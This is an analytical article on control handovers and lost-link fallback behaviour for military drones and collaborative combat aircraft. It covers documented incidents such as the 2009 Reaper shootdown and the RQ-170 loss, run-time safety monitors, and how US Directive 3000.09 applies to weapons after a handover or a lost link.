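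If more autonomy lets the drone work alone for 120 seconds instead of 60, the fan-out rises from five to nine under the simple formula, or from three to five with 15 seconds of waiting. But a pilot who deals with a drone half as often may know less about what it is doing, and Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom, like overload, can reduce awareness. The extra autonomy also has to cover the task the pilot needs help with. Software that flies a better patrol won't help a pilot who has trouble deciding which of six radar contacts is hostile.

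Software can also take over part of the pilot's work while the pilot keeps control of the drone. In *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System*, Heilemann and Schulte tested software that gave a hint, simplified the task or took it over, with German Air Force pilots who commanded drones from a crewed aircraft. A hint is the easiest of the three to ignore or correct, but the pilot has to read it and then do the work.

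Starsage goes further by doing part of the battle manager's job. In August 2025 the US Air Force and Navy tested it with pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s during a joint exercise. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* describes this as the first time US fighter pilots had taken direction from an AI air battle manager. Starsage compared the pilots' progress reports with its sensor data and the air tasking order, then confirmed that the required aircraft were airborne.

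The chief executive of Raft AI, which makes Starsage, says Starsage cuts pilots' response times from minutes to seconds. Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon conducts first test of AI air battle manager with U.S. pilots* gives her reasoning: a human battle manager has to help several pilots at once, while each pilot can have a separate software agent. That would remove the wait for a battle manager's attention, which is a real source of delay. But the figure comes from the company selling the product, and faster responses don't necessarily mean a lower workload, since pilots may have more messages to read.

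The Starsage test also dealt with directing pilots rather than taking over their drones. If the software took over a drone from an overloaded pilot, it would need the same briefing on the pilot's intentions as a human battle manager. Agents helping different pilots would also have to coordinate, or they could send two drones after the same target and leave another uncovered. Human battle managers, who can see the whole fight, are there partly to prevent this.

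## Four drones that lost their controllers

An overloaded pilot can give up control of a drone because the drone still receives orders. Once it no longer receives valid messages from any controller, it can only follow its lost-link logic, the instructions that people loaded earlier. Typically, the drone waits in case the interruption is brief, tries to reconnect, and then begins a fallback behaviour.

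### From silence to a fallback

A timer starts when the last valid message arrives. Choosing its length involves the same trade-off between false alarms and delay as choosing when a grant of control expires, but the two periods can differ. A grant might expire after five seconds so that a battle manager can take control, while the drone continues its task for another minute or two before doing anything that disrupts the mission.

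During that time the drone can switch to another antenna or frequency, try a satellite instead of line-of-sight radio, and call other stations on its list of authorised controllers. Four attempts of 15 seconds each take a minute, in which a drone flying at 200 metres a second covers 12 kilometres. It can also climb to extend the range of a line-of-sight link. A ground antenna 10 metres high can reach a drone about 290 kilometres away if the drone is at 15,000 feet, the height set in the Nogales drone's routine. That is more than three times the range for a drone at 300 metres. Over enemy territory, climbing exposes the drone to more radars, and an enemy can locate it by its radio transmissions.

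If nobody answers, the software chooses among the options that the mission planner has allowed.

| Fallback | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The controller is probably keeping radio silence | Nobody can stop the drone if the situation changes |
| Wait in an orbit | The break is likely to be short | The drone burns fuel and is an easy target |
| Return to base | The drone has enough fuel and a safe route | The mission loses a drone that may be working perfectly |
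| Join a crewed aircraft | A fighter is close enough to restore a short link | The drone may not find the fighter, or may reveal it to an enemy |
| Land elsewhere | The base is too far away or under attack | The other airfield may not be ready |
| End the flight | The drone can't stay in safe airspace | The wreck may hit people or fall into enemy hands |

A planner can combine these. For example, the drone might wait ten minutes, then return to base, or end its flight over empty ground if it can't reach the base.

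### How long a drone can wait

Fuel limits the waiting time. Suppose a drone is 600 kilometres from base and flies at 200 metres a second. The return takes 600,000 / 200 = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. If it has fuel for 70 minutes and must land with 10 minutes' worth in reserve, then:

waiting time = fuel − reserve − return time = 70 − 10 − 50 = 10 minutes

This assumes the drone stays the same distance from base and burns fuel at a constant rate. If it continues a task that takes it directly away from base, each minute adds another minute to the return, so it has to turn round after five minutes. Another airfield 240 kilometres away is a 20-minute flight, so if the drone can land there, it can wait for 40 minutes.

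Wind also affects how long the drone can wait. A headwind of 20 metres a second cuts its groundspeed to 180 metres a second, so the return takes almost 56 minutes and the drone can wait for just over four minutes. With a headwind of 40 metres a second, the return takes 62.5 minutes, and the drone would use part of its reserve even if it left at once. A waiting time fixed before takeoff could therefore be badly wrong by the time the link fails. The drone should recalculate it throughout the flight, and its controller should be able to see the result.

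### A Reaper heads for Tajikistan

On 13 September 2009, a US crew lost control of an armed Reaper over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace when a crewed US aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote part of the north. It hit a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m., and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

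The pilot of the crewed aircraft, an F-15E fighter, fired a Sidewinder missile. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* describes this as the first time a pilot had to shoot down a stray drone. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the order came only after the crew had tried every way to regain control without success.

A year later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) summarised a more detailed account that the New York Times had taken from Pentagon documents published by WikiLeaks. The drone was heading for Tajikistan, and the F-15E took off from Bagram Airfield as a last resort. Its missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. The controller then regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into the mountain.

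The two versions are compatible, but in the second, the F-15E pilot and the Reaper's controller share responsibility for where the drone came down. That detail comes from leaked documents reported by two publications, so it is less certain than the shootdown itself.

It is also unclear from public accounts whether the drone failed to start its lost-link routine or the routine contained an error. Reapers normally follow a preset route when they lose their link, as the one at Nogales tried to do, and nobody would have planned a route into Tajikistan.

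A fighter can serve as the last safeguard only if it arrives in time. At 100 metres a second, roughly a Reaper's cruising speed, a drone 100 kilometres from a border takes about 17 minutes to reach it. A jet drone flying at 250 metres a second takes less than seven. Stopping faster drones would require a fighter already in the air or equipment inside the drone.

### A Fire Scout flies towards Washington

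The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds. On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators were testing one at Patuxent River in Maryland when they lost the link about 75 minutes after takeoff. FlightGlobal reports that it veered northwest instead of returning to base as it should have. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman who also said it was meant to return to the airfield immediately.

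Other accounts differ from the Navy spokesman's. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says the helicopter should have circled, and Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* says it should have landed. All three accounts could describe parts of one routine, in which the helicopter flies back, circles and lands, but the spokesman's is the best evidence.

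The Fire Scout flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. The operators moved to another ground control station, regained control and ordered it to land at Webster Field, part of the naval air station. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) puts the time out of control at about 20 minutes. At the average speed these figures imply, the helicopter would have needed roughly another 35 minutes to cover the remaining 40 miles to Washington.

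Air defence and civil aviation authorities both received alerts. *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, from CBS News, cites a Navy spokesman as saying that the Navy had told the Federal Aviation Administration the aircraft was its own. This was useful because air traffic controllers who know what an aircraft is can keep others away from it, though they could not have predicted where this one would go next.

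The Navy attributed the failed return to a software fault and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an "unfortunate user action" played a part. Engadget blames the software for the loss of contact as well. The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, says the Navy refused to release its investigation report, so the public can't easily settle these points.

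Moving control to another station worked well here, whereas a similar move at Nogales stopped the engine. The Fire Scout's recovery supports having a second station that the crew has already prepared for the aircraft. It doesn't prove that the first station was faulty, because the link might have returned anyway.

### An RQ-170 comes down in Iran

Iran announced on 4 December 2011 that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy US reconnaissance drone. Four days later, Iranian television showed an almost intact aircraft that closely resembled one. According to AIN (2011), NATO's force in Afghanistan had admitted that operators had lost control of an unarmed US drone over western Afghanistan late the previous week.

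Loren Thompson, a defence analyst who worked as a consultant for the drone's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, told Dawn (2011) that the drone would fly itself back to the base it had left if it lost its data link. It didn't return, and an industry executive agreed that this suggested a "catastrophic" malfunction.

The two governments disagree about the cause. Iran's mission to the United Nations, in *Identical letters dated 8 December 2011* (2011), accused the United States of violating Iranian airspace. *Iran UN Letter* (2011), published by The Iran Primer, puts the drone 250 kilometres inside the country, near the city of Tabas, where it met "prompt and forceful action" by Iran's armed forces. Iranian media credited an electronic warfare unit. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Good Morning America said there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind". President Barack Obama asked Iran to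 return the drone, according to the Associated Press.

Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version. Iran could present the capture as a victory, while the United States could avoid admitting that an opponent had defeated one of its most secret aircraft. The intact airframe makes Iran's first claim, that it had shot the drone down, harder to believe, but does not rule out electronic interference.

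The drone's failure to return is also weak evidence for the executive's conclusion. A malfunction could have stopped it from flying home, but so could interference with its navigation equipment. Officials told Dawn that Iran was unlikely to have jammed the drone because the drone's control link was heavily encrypted. Encryption makes false commands hard to send, but a jammer can still drown out real ones with noise. Some of these doubts were also raised before the television pictures appeared, partly because Iran hadn't shown any.

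In the Los Angeles Times article *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets*, Kevin Gambold of the consultancy Unmanned Experts said that a drone with sensors as secret as the RQ-170's would have a mechanism to disable or destroy it if operators lost control. If the RQ-170 had one, it evidently did not destroy the airframe, though it might have erased data. Iranian television later reported that experts had almost finished recovering the drone's data, but outsiders could not check this claim.

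### A Russian fighter shoots down an S-70

On 5 October 2024, near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine, people on the ground filmed one jet firing on another. The wreckage was from a Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik, a Russian combat drone that weighs more than 20 tonnes and is meant to work with the crewed Su-57 fighter. Its purpose is similar to a CCA's, but it is far larger than the US prototypes.

Ukrainian officials first claimed that their own forces had shot down a Russian aircraft, according to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*. Videos suggested that a Russian fighter had shot it down instead. Overt Defense's *Prototype Russian S-70 Stealthy Drone Crashes In Eastern Ukraine* (2024) cites Russian bloggers who say that the drone stopped responding to commands, and that an Su-57 flying with it shot it down after attempts to restore control failed. Jennings,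 in *Ukraine conflict*, could not confirm from the video that the fighter was an Su-57.

Russian news channels quoted unnamed officials who said the drone malfunctioned during a test flight and was shot down for safety reasons. But the wreckage included part of a glide bomb, which made Jennings think the drone was on a combat mission. Both could be true, since Russia often tries out new weapons in combat.

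Why Russia lost control of the drone remains unknown. BBC News' *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that analysts suspected Ukrainian jamming and that neither government had commented officially. Khomenko's *British Intelligence Labels Downing of Russia’s “Okhotnik” Drone a Costly Military Blunder* reports that the British Ministry of Defence also judged that Russia had lost control of the drone and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. None of these accounts describes the fallback that Russia had programmed, but if the drone was supposed to turn back or destroy itself, it did neither in time.

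A drone flying with a crewed fighter should have a good chance of recovering its link. The BBC cites a Ukrainian aviation expert who thought the Su-57 might have been relaying signals from a ground station. A direct radio link between two aircraft that close together is hard to jam, so a fault inside the drone is at least as plausible as jamming. If there was such a fault, another controller could not have helped, even from nearby.

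The fighter's pilot had little time. The drone came down about 20 kilometres beyond the front line, a distance that a jet flying at 200 metres a second covers in 100 seconds. To shoot it down, the pilot had to fly a valuable crewed aircraft over Ukrainian air defences. TWZ's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) describes keeping a fighter ready to destroy a stray drone as a normal precaution, but the location as very risky.

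The shot prevented Ukraine from capturing a complete S-70, but Ukrainian forces recovered large pieces. A former Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the wreckage could provide "tremendous insight" into Russian drone and stealth technology (*Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*).

### Losses that drew less attention

These four incidents became famous because the drones crossed borders, approached a capital or revealed secret technology. In a more ordinary case, a drone loses its link and disappears, as a Predator did on 13 May 2009. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) says the aircraft lost its return link, which carries data from the drone to the ground. It never returned to base, and nobody found a crash site.

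A fault of this kind can keep a fallback timer from starting. If orders still reach the drone but its reports don't reach the crew, the drone may carry on as normal while the crew can't see what it is doing. To prevent this, each message from the ground could acknowledge the drone's latest report, and the drone could start the timer when the acknowledgements stop.

Sometimes the fault that breaks a drone's data link also stops it from following its fallback plan. On a Predator in June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire and damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls before the engine failed. The U.S. Air Force found that this prevented the drone from flying its lost-link route.

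Another Predator disappeared on 4 September 2017, about 16 hours into a mission. Air Force Times' *Predator drone crashed after signal loss, report says* (2019) reports that the satellite link failed about one minute after a new crew took over. U.S. Air Force investigators could not establish why the link failed or why the crew could not restore it, and they found too little evidence to name any contributing factor.

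The timing looks suspicious, but it does not justify blaming the handover on its own. If the mission had included three crew changes, a failure at a random moment would have had about a 1-in-320 chance of falling within the minute after one of them. But the Air Force has lost many drones, and among 50 unrelated link failures on similar flights, the chance of at least one such coincidence is about one in seven. Still, keeping the outgoing crew at hand for ten minutes after every handover would take little effort, and they would remember which settings they had just been using.

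Militarnyi's *Unknown UAV Crashes in Afghanistan, Likely MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) lists a more recent loss, a Reaper that malfunctioned off South Korea in November 2025 and lost contact with its ground station.

### Predictable to whom?

Air traffic controllers want a drone to do the same thing every time it loses its link. If they know its route, its height and when it will leave its orbit, they can move other aircraft out of its way.

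An enemy can use the same knowledge. If drones always fly home when they lose their links, an enemy can drive them away by jamming alone. Suppose they turn for home after two minutes without a link. If the jamming lasts 20 minutes, they fly away for 18 and need another 18 to return, so they are gone for 36. Each extra minute of jamming adds two minutes to their absence, until they reach base. An enemy who knows their route home could also place a missile battery beneath it, and one who knows where they orbit could attack them there.

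Sending the drones to wait at a point 100 kilometres back would reduce the damage. The trip would take a little over eight minutes each way, so 20 minutes of jamming would keep them away for about 26. The waiting point should be near a crewed aircraft or under a friendly relay, where the drones are more likely to recover their links.

Varying the route also helps, but it doesn't remove the danger. Suppose there are four equally good routes home and the enemy can guard only one. If four drones fly home together on a randomly chosen route, there is a 25% chance that all four meet the defences. If each chooses its own route at random, the chance that at least one meets the defences rises to 68%, though probably not all four will. On average, one drone meets them in either case. Splitting up makes losing the whole group less likely, but separated drones can't protect each other.

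A fallback can be predictable to friendly forces but not to an enemy. Planners could choose the fallback routes shortly before takeoff and send them to air traffic controllers and battle managers over encrypted links. They would need to change the routes often, because an enemy can learn a pattern by jamming drones repeatedly and watching how they respond, and a captured drone might contain the settings for its last flight.

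The rules can also depend on where the drone is. Over friendly territory, it could follow a fixed procedure that civil controllers know, and over enemy territory, it could follow instructions written for that mission. This is probably the best compromise, but it depends on accurate navigation. If an enemy has interfered with the drone's navigation, it may follow the wrong procedure as well as fly the wrong route.

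### A safety monitor with a short list of rules

Mission autonomy software is too complicated to test in every situation it may meet. Engineers can limit the consequences of errors that testing misses by adding a separate safety monitor, an approach called run-time assurance. This small program continually compares the aircraft's state with a few fixed limits. If the aircraft is about to break one, the monitor disconnects the mission autonomy from the controls and flies a simple manoeuvre, such as a climb or a turn away from a border.

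US F-16s already have a system of this kind for crewed flight. It calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot doesn't react, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

For a drone, the limits might include a minimum height, a boundary on the map and the latest time at which it can leave for base. In the fuel example above, the monitor would turn the drone towards home after ten minutes even if the mission autonomy software would otherwise keep searching. The monitor doesn't have to analyse why the software would continue, which keeps it small enough to test far more thoroughly than the software it supervises.

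It has to act well before the aircraft reaches a limit. An aircraft in a level turn follows a circle of this radius:

radius = speed² / (*g* × tan(bank angle))

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 200 metres a second and a 45-degree bank, the radius is about 4.1 kilometres. A drone flying straight at a border therefore has to start turning at least 4.1 kilometres away. If the monitor takes two seconds to react, the distance grows to about 4.5 kilometres, and with a gentler bank of 30 degrees it exceeds 7. Uncertainty about the drone's position adds more.

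A boundary monitor might have turned the Fire Scout back long before its operators regained control, but only if the fault that stopped the helicopter from returning did not also affect the monitor. If the same program contains both the fallback and the monitor, one error can disable both.

The monitor also shares equipment with the rest of the aircraft. At Nogales it could have detected the descent but could not have stopped it without engine power. A monitor also cannot keep the aircraft from crossing a border if its position data are wrong. Comparing those data with an independent source of position can reveal a sudden disagreement. Sensors that add up the aircraft's movements since takeoff are one such source, but their errors grow over a long flight.

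Some decisions need information that a monitor doesn't have. It can determine that the link is silent, but not whether the pilot is dead or hiding, or whether an airfield within reach is still in friendly hands. If crossing a border is the only way to avoid crashing into a town, a rule against crossing it leads to the wrong decision. Planners can rank the limits in advance, for example by putting people on the ground above borders and borders above the loss of the aircraft, but cases they did not foresee may still arise.

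Ending the flight is the hardest rule to write. A drone keeps gliding after its engine stops. If it glides 10 metres forward for each metre it descends, a drone at 9,000 metres can travel 90 kilometres, far enough to cross the border that the rule was meant to protect. The monitor could instead steer it into a steep dive over ground that planners have marked as empty. That requires an accurate map and working controls, and a false alarm would destroy a healthy aircraft.

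### When somebody else answers

A link may return during a fallback, and the first person to make contact may not be the one who lost it. In the fuel example, suppose a fighter pilot's link fails, and the drone waits for ten minutes and then heads home. After 25 minutes, a battle manager establishes contact. The drone has 35 minutes of fuel left, but it needs 25 to reach base and 10 in reserve, so the battle manager can't send it back to the fight or give it another task. The battle manager could send it to another airfield within 25 minutes' flight.

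The drone should therefore report its fuel, the time it can spare, why it is flying home, which step of the routine it has reached, and any faults. Otherwise, the battle manager could mistake a planned turn for a malfunction, or order the drone to climb when it is staying low to avoid traffic. The old task and its weapons settings need to be handled separately, since the situation may have changed while the drone was out of contact.

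The drone should stay on its fallback route until an authorised controller has taken control and sent a new order. A returning signal proves only that a radio works, and air traffic controllers may have cleared the route for the drone.

A drone that turned back every time its link returned could run out of fuel. Suppose the link returns one minute after the drone has started for home. The drone turns back, takes a minute to reach its old position, and loses the link again. If it then waits another ten minutes, it will have only 48 minutes of fuel left for the 50-minute flight home. The waiting time must be a single allowance for the whole flight that does not reset when contact returns.

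The original pilot's link may recover a few seconds after the battle manager's. Numbered grants would keep the drone from obeying both controllers, but the pilot might still expect it to resume the patrol. The drone can send a short message over the pilot's link stating its new controller, its destination and whether it can come back.

Other people may also be acting as if nobody controls the drone. In the 2009 case, a fighter had already fired when the Reaper's controller regained the link. If contact returns a minute before the shot, the new controller has to tell the fighter pilot at once. The pilot then needs proof that the drone is obeying, such as a turn in a direction the pilot and controller have just agreed on. If the border is only a minute away, the controller may not have time to give that proof.

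### What the public knows about CCAs

The US Air Force has not published the fallback rules for its CCAs. Some secrecy makes sense, since an enemy could use details such as the timers and routes. But without the rules, outsiders can't judge whether the drones would behave sensibly after losing contact. The descriptions of the test flights focus on what controllers ordered the aircraft to do, and include no deliberate loss of every link. Four years after Penney urged the Air Force to prepare "comm-out" plans, there is little public evidence of how far it has got.

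A YFQ-42A crash on 6 April 2026 had a different cause. The aircraft went down shortly after taking off from a General Atomics-owned airport in the California desert. It was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. AIAA's *GA-ASI YFQ-42A CCA Prototype Crashes During California Test Flight* (2026) relays a report that this was the programme's first known flight mishap. General Atomics announced the accident the same day in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) and paused test flights.

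General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software and, after a joint review with the Air Force, resumed YFQ-42A flights by 21 May, about six weeks after the accident. Its president told Aviation Week, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot designed for the CCA prototype.

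Neither company statement mentions a lost link or a handover. The accident is still relevant to fallback behaviour, because a drone that has lost its controller depends on its autopilot for every turn on the way home. Putting the fallback in the flight-control software protects it from a change of mission autonomy, but not from an error in the flight-control software itself. A safety monitor that used the faulty autopilot's weight figure could be wrong in the same way.

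The drone's weight and balance also change in flight as it burns fuel and releases weapons. A CCA might fire one missile, keep another under the opposite wing and then lose its link. Flight tests of the fallback should include that uneven load, with a safety pilot on a separate link who can take over if the autopilot mishandles it.

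## Weapons after a handover or a lost link: US Directive 3000.09

A drone may change controllers or lose its link after somebody has approved its weapon for use against a particular target. Whether it may still fire depends partly on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a version that omits the original's sentence on what armed drones must not do when communications fail.

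### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a human in the loop selects each target or specific target group, even if software finds, tracks and ranks the targets and chooses when to fire. A weapon with a human on or out of the loop is autonomous.

A specific target group has to be a particular set of objects, such as one flight of four enemy fighters. A pilot who tells a CCA to attack any Su-27 it meets hasn't selected a group, because a model of aircraft doesn't count. In *Noteworthy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the old version of the directive, calls this definition the most significant clarification in the new one.

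The directive defines an operator as a person. If software standing in for a battle manager chose a target and sent it to the drone, no operator would have selected that target. The drone and the software would together be an autonomous weapon, even though the drone only acted on the target it was sent.

### Human judgment and the senior review

Both versions of the directive require that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither specifies what level is appropriate or who decides, as Human Rights Watch (2023) complained. The directive permits autonomous weapons, so the phrase can't mean that a person must pick every target. A commander can also exercise judgment beforehand, by choosing where, when and against what a weapon may operate.

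This vagueness is somewhat useful because the time available for human approval varies. A ship's crew facing twenty missiles can't approve each shot separately, while a crew planning an attack beside a town usually has time to approve it. But the wording gives engineers few criteria for testing a drone, and it leaves open whether the judgment has to come from whoever controls the drone when it fires.

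Most autonomous weapons need a senior review. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer. A second approval is needed before the weapon enters service, and for that one the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check that the weapon stays within limits of time and area, that its design and intended use account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that trained operators can understand what it is doing.

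Some weapons are exempt. The examples in the right-hand column are interpretations, because the directive does not mention CCAs.

| Exempt from senior review | How a CCA might qualify |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A person selects every target |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks on them, and target only equipment | It shoots down missiles aimed at an E-7 |
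| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones, and target only equipment | It shoots down a missile aimed at another CCA |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment | It jams a radar |

Scharre points out that the exemption for defending drones is new and lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. The exemption could matter a great deal to a group of CCAs, but a weapon counts as supervised because its designers gave operators a way to stop it, and a lost link removes that ability. The directive doesn't settle whether a drone may keep defending nearby drones in this mode when no operator can stop it. Switching the mode off whenever the link fails would be safer for people but would leave the drones less protected.

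In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Under the 2012 version, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, although another paragraph still requires the services to check the legality of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. The U.S. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* also requires notice of waivers.

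Outsiders know little about the reviews. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been reviewed.

A CCA probably avoids the review as long as a person has to select each target, but that exemption may be easy to lose. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. After a software update, a CCA would need a review if its new mission autonomy could select targets and the Air Force intended to use that mode, unless another exemption applied.

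### The sentence about lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms, or integrated with them, to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapon would not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The rule would cover an armed CCA. A drone that lost its link could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected.

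Removing the lost-link sentence probably changed less than it seems. A drone that began choosing its own targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, and the 2023 version requires senior review of such weapons unless they are exempt. Even in 2012, senior officials could approve a drone that did not comply with the rule. Scharre annotated the changes at length without mentioning this one.

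But the old version was stricter in two ways. It set out what the drone must not do, whereas the 2023 exemption depends on which modes designers intend the drone to have. Its exemptions for supervised weapons also covered only the defence of bases and vehicles with people in them, so a drone that selected targets to defend another drone needed senior approval.

The closest thing in the 2023 version to the missing sentence is a rule that only works if somebody has set limits. A weapon has to complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone with no link can't get that input, so it has to stop if it can't stay within those constraints.

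### Another revision

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive again. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, which ran out on 3 September, and must review the directive every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The update could include rules on handovers.

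No new text appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can apply, but it may no longer be in force.

The rewrite has worried some members of Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any change that compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier order implied that the Pentagon would reassess its previous restraints. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal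 force.

In 2022, Kunkel told reporters that a person would consent to weapons leaving a CCA. This is the Air Force's firmest public promise on CCAs, and it goes further than the directive. But it isn't a rule, and it doesn't specify how long consent lasts, so a person might give it ten minutes before the drone fires.

### One approval, four complications

Suppose an F-22 pilot, looking through a CCA's camera, sees a mobile missile launcher on an empty road. The pilot approves an attack, and the CCA needs two minutes to get within range. Besides the directive, the pilot has to follow the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how the military may use force.

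**Control passes to a battle manager before the CCA fires.** The launcher is still a target that an operator selected, so the CCA would be acting as a semi-autonomous weapon if it fired. The directive doesn't specify whether the approval remains valid after the pilot gives up control. But it requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to take appropriate care, and that now includes both the pilot and the battle manager.

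The rules of engagement must specify whether the approval carries over and whether this battle manager may approve such an attack. The best default is probably to suspend the approval until the battle manager has checked and confirmed the target. The launcher may escape in the meantime, but without the suspension the battle manager would take over a CCA that could fire at any moment, for reasons only the pilot knows. If the CCA is seconds from firing, the pilot should finish or cancel the attack before handing over.

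**The link fails before the CCA fires.** The 2012 sentence would have allowed the attack because the pilot had selected the target. The 2023 version allows it only within the limits that the pilot and commander intended, and the directive gives no figures for those limits. The rules of engagement have to set an expiry time and an area, and specify whether the CCA needs a working link when it releases the weapon.

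The right figures depend on how far the target can move. At 60 kilometres an hour, the launcher covers a kilometre a minute. If the CCA loses sight of it, the launcher could be anywhere within a circle of about 3 square kilometres after one minute, 28 after three and 314 after ten. The larger circles may well contain a second launcher, or a lorry that looks like one. A CCA that attacked whichever vehicle looked most like a launcher would be selecting a target by type, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The approval should therefore lapse as soon as the CCA loses track of the launcher, even if there is time left.

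**The link fails, and the launcher then drives into a crowded market.** The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and an attacker who realises this must call it off. The directive requires people to follow that law and designers to make unintended engagements unlikely. It defines unintended engagements to include unacceptable collateral damage. Human Rights Watch feared that the 2023 wording had narrowed the definition to attacks on the wrong target, but the definition still mentions collateral damage.

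The directive doesn't explain how a CCA with no link would recognise the problem. The pilot weighed the value of the launcher against the risk of a strike on an empty road, but nobody has considered whether it justifies the risk in a market. The rules of engagement could set conditions that the software can check without making that judgment. For example, the CCA could abort if the launcher left the approved stretch of road, came within 500 metres of a building on the map, or had people near it. These conditions would also stop some lawful attacks, such as one on a launcher about to fire at a city. Planners would also have to choose beforehand where the CCA should steer a bomb that is already falling.

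**If the pilot orders the CCA to fire and the battle manager orders it to hold**, the directive has no rule for resolving the conflict. It requires protection against interference by unauthorised people, but both are authorised. Getting further input from an operator doesn't help either, because the CCA already has two conflicting inputs. The rules of engagement have to give engagement authority to one person at a time, and the software has to enforce that.

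It would make sense to let only the holder of engagement authority approve an attack but let any authorised controller stop one, because a mistaken order to hold usually does less harm than a mistaken shot. This would require an exception to the numbered grants of control described earlier. Otherwise the CCA would reject a stop order from a pilot who no longer controlled it, even if the pilot had just noticed a school bus. The CCA should accept a stop order whatever its number, provided it can verify the sender. But a captured station, or one in error, could then disarm every drone within reach, so each stop order should apply to a single target, and the holder of engagement authority should be able to overrule it after acknowledging it.

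### Who answers for the attack?

If the CCA kills civilians unlawfully after a handover, one could argue that nobody is answerable:

1. A person is answerable for an unlawful attack only if they knew enough to see that it was wrong and had the power to stop it.
2. The pilot knew about the target but had given up control, and so could not stop the attack.
3. The battle manager could have stopped the attack but did not know enough about the target.
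4. The commanders who set up the arrangement and the engineers who wrote the software did not know about this attack.
5. Software can't be answerable for anything.
6. So nobody is answerable.

The first premise is too strong because it requires one person to have the knowledge and the power at the same moment. People can also be at fault for what they did earlier or for what they should have known. A pilot who approved the attack without looking for civilians and a battle manager who accepted the armed drone without asking what it was about to attack can both be at fault for the same deaths.

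Command responsibility weakens the fourth premise. Under this doctrine, commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. NSPM-11 also keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal. If subordinates had already made unlawful attacks based on old approvals that nobody had checked, a commander who let the practice continue could not escape liability just by not knowing about the latest attack.

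The drone could supply the evidence by logging who held each authority, who approved the target and when, what picture that person saw, and what the drone then showed the next controller. The 2023 directive already requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit, though it doesn't mention handovers. In the launcher case, a log might show that the pilot approved the attack at 14:00:10, that the battle manager took control at 14:01:40, and that the CCA fired at 14:02:05 without the battle manager having opened the image of the target. Investigators could then ask why the software let anyone accept the drone without opening the image.

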